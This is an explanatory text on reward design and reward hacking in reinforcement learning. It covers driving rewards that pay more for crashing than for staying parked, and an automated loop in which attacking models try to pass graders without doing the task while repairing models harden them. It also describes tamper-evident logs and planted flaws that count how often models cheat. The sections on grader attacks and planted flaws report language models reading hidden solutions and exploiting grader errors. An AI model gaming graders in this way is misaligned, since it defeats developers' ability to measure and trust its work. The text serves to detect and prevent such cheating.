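Damage ranges from 0 to 1. On a one-kilometre route, the car that crashes earns 500 for progress and perhaps a few points for speed. It loses at most 0.00002 for damage, which is what it earns for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The parked car earns 0. Of the nine rewards that allowed this comparison, seven gave a higher return for crashing than for staying parked.

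A reward can rank the outcomes correctly and still encourage reckless driving. Isele and colleagues' reward for crossing a road junction gives 1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of a fifth of a second. A car that waits out the 20-second limit gets −1. Suppose that a successful crossing takes five seconds, so it returns 0.75, and that a crash halfway returns about −10.1. If p is the chance of success, driving and waiting are equally good when

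0.75p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p ≈ 0.84. The agent should therefore cross even if it crashes on nearly one attempt in six.

Knox and colleagues converted such thresholds into kilometres per collision and compared them with a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that, although one was for a racing game. Even the strictest reward would be higher for driving than for staying parked at 2,000 times those teenagers' crash rate.

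A heavy penalty for every crash may teach an inexperienced agent never to move, which is one argument for small penalties. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can keep the full penalty in the task definition, start training with a smaller one and raise it as the agent improves.

These comparisons work only where people agree, and they reveal only the faults that the chosen outcomes expose. For example, a designer might miss the fault in rewarding a taxi for the share of the route it completes without comparing a taxi that always stops halfway with one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest. Both average 50%, but most passengers would prefer the second. In his lecture slides, Knox suggests choosing rewards whose total has a plain meaning. One example is the maze's −1 per step, and another is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, which makes the expected return the probability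 of winning. People can judge these totals more easily than a weighted sum of speed, damage and lane position.

### Attacking the grader and repairing it

When training a language model, the designer also needs to know whether an attempt could pass the grader without completing the task. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three leading models were told to look for such shortcuts in 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. The models found them in 409 tasks (22%) without seeing the graders' code.

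The researchers then built an automatic process to repair graders:

1. A program runs a known solution and lists the files it changes. From then on, only files on this list go to a separate sandbox, where the grader checks them. This protects the grader and the software it runs on from direct changes by the agent.
2. An attacking model reads the grader's code and tries to pass without doing the task.
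3. If it succeeds, a repairing model changes the grader, the agent's sandbox or the list of files.
4. The process accepts the repair only if a reviewer finds that it hasn't altered the task, all the stored honest solutions still pass, and a model that hasn't seen the grader can solve the task from scratch.
5. The attacker starts again on the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

A fairly weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did this work on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Stronger models then attacked the results. The table gives the share of attempts by Claude Opus 5 that succeeded:

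| | Original | Separate sandbox only | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacks without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks using published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with access to the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation stopped most of the known attacks but barely affected an attacker who could read the grader's code. Repeated repairs helped more against that attacker. A single repair based on up to 15 earlier attacks, with the same safeguards, left the attacker's success rate at 83.3%, because a repair can leave other weaknesses or create new ones.

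Even so, the attacks with access to the code still worked most of the time. An agent in training usually can't read the grader, but it can make many attempts, and training reinforces whatever passes. Attacks without help are therefore only a rough guide to how likely it is to exploit the grader. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect on training to future work. They also chose tasks that Luna could solve, so the results don't show whether a weak model can repair graders for tasks it can't solve.

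The conditions in step 4 matter because the easiest way to stop cheating is to reject more work. Without them, attackers with access to the code succeeded slightly less often (57.5%), but honest attempts passed only 71.2% of the time. In one case, a repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but left out a file that a different honest solution needed, and only the fresh attempt exposed the error. Even with these safeguards, Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate on SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, fell from 92.5% to 84.5% after the repairs.

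### Evidence the agent cannot write

A separate sandbox protects the grader, but the grader still can't detect whether the agent broke a rule on the way or reported a test it never ran. Ghosh addresses this in the environments that included the version-sorting task and the leaked key. A program outside the agent's reach records each command, network request and opening of a forbidden file, and adds a cryptographic signature. After the episode, a grader with no network connection computes the reward from these records and the final state of the task. If anyone has altered a record, the signature no longer matches and the reward is 0.

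The grader checks the effects of commands rather than their wording, so opening a forbidden file counts as a violation whichever command opened it. A claim about a test has to match the recorded result. Anyone with the records can recompute the reward, so a developer can investigate a suspicious score long after the episode.

Ghosh's release test for graders uses two honest solutions for each task, based on different methods, which makes it less likely that the grader accepts only one way of doing the task. Most of the scripted cheats complete the whole task honestly and add a single violation, so a score of 0 shows that the grader detected that violation. The three published tasks use 40 different cheats.

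Trial runs and a hostile review revealed flaws that the first set of cheats had missed, as well as honest work that scored 0. Ghosh turned each case into a new test and released a new version of the task. Anthropic's rule that repaired environments must pass a fresh review serves the same purpose, since a repair can introduce a new fault.

No set of scripts covers every cheat. Opus 5.5 took no rewarded shortcut in the 127 episodes, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2% per episode. At a rate of 1%, a training run of 10,000 episodes would contain about 100 rewarded shortcuts, and training would make them more common. Ghosh warns that a policy trained against his graders may find holes that ordinary episodes don't reveal. He also documents one flawed solution to the version-sorting task that would earn full reward.

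The strict scoring also has a drawback for training. An attempt earns 1 only if it meets every requirement, so a model that fails and admits it gets the same reward as one that fails and lies. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scored 0 on all three of its attempts at an earlier version of the sorting task, although its reports were honest. Ghosh publishes the score for each requirement separately, so a developer can give some credit for an honest report.

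### Planting flaws to count cheating

Developers also need to know how readily a model will use flaws they missed. Reading transcripts to find out is slow, and a language model doing the reading can make mistakes. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, instead plant flaws on purpose and have a program record each time a model uses one. They added a simulated file system to 21 text games, with flaws such as a file containing the answer or an error in the game's code.

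Twelve models used a planted flaw in 17% of runs on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The rate depended heavily on the type of flaw. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answers but exploited errors in the code in 28% of runs. In separate experiments with five models, cheating became more common as the games became harder. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

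Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, extended the method to 89 command-line tasks by adding a folder with the solution and the grader's tests. They ran five models under five sets of instructions:

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any unintended shortcut | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Don't read this folder | 0% | 16.3% |

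The general warning is the most realistic case, since a developer can't name a flaw that nobody has found. It helped four of the five models, but Gemini opened the files more often with the warning than without it.

A recorded access doesn't prove that a model intended to cheat. The note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them, so a model without further instructions might open them out of curiosity. The count also leaves out cheating through flaws that the researchers didn't plant, so it is a lower bound on cheating. It doesn't show how much a model will cheat on other tests, either. GLM-5.2 cheated more than three other models on these tasks but less than the same three on ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by cheating.

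Planted flaws test whether the model cheats, while Zeng's attacks and Ghosh's scripts test the grader. A developer could plant flaws during training to see whether cheating is increasing, but would have to make sure that the model earns no reward for exploiting them. Otherwise the environment would teach the model to cheat.

### When a secure grader rewards the wrong thing

A protected measurement can still measure the wrong thing. If a developer put CARLA's driving reward into one of Ghosh's signed environments and a car drove 500 metres and crashed, the records would be accurate and the grader would correctly give the car a reward of about 500.

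Zeng and colleagues' attacker can find some gaps of this kind, because a judge compares each passing attempt with the task's instructions. But the judge can't detect a violation of a requirement that the instructions leave out. If a robot is told to collect cans and the instructions don't mention the vase, both the grader and the judge will count the robot as successful even if it breaks the vase. Comparing outcomes could reveal the omission if somebody thought to ask whether a full bin and a broken vase were better than a half-full bin and an intact one.

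Checking the grader would not have found the problem with CoinRun either, because the fault was in the training levels. To find it, a designer has to compare those levels with the environments where the agent will operate.

### Recording the choices

A check applies only to the reward and environment as they were when it was made, so later designers need to know what has changed since. Research papers often omit the details needed to tell. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one fully described the reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. As in the pit example, changing any of these can change the best policy.

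*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed a standard document for such choices, to be written before deployment. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, developed this into a document that designers keep updating while the system is in use. It has six sections:

- **System details:** who runs the system, and when the reward applies.
- **Optimisation intent:** what the reward is for, which measures it leaves out, and known cases of reward hacking in similar systems.
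- **Institutional interface:** whom the system affects, and how they can contest its decisions.
- **Implementation:** how the designers chose and weighted the reward's terms, and when the measurements are valid.
- **Evaluation:** how they tested the system, and how far the results apply to real use.
- **Maintenance:** when to review the report, which events require an earlier review, and what has changed and why.

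A model card, the more common kind of document, describes a trained model at one point in time. Gilbert and colleagues argue that even a series of model cards would not record why the designers chose an objective or what evidence would change their minds. In their report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and planned to improve with users' feedback, they ask how often Meta will retrain the model, which outputs would lead the company to take the chatbot offline, and who can veto its use.

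Regular updates are useful because a system can change more than just its users. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) points out that a news recommender rewarded for clicks may lead editors to write more sensational headlines, even though its designers treated the supply of articles as fixed. Testing the original environment would not reveal this effect.

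Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the format with examples but don't test whether it prevents failures. A report also helps only if someone measures the right things and acts on the results. For the can-collecting robot, the report could usefully record the share of low-charge searches that end with a flat battery. It could require the owner to retrain the robot once that share passes about 20%, the point at which recharging becomes the better choice.
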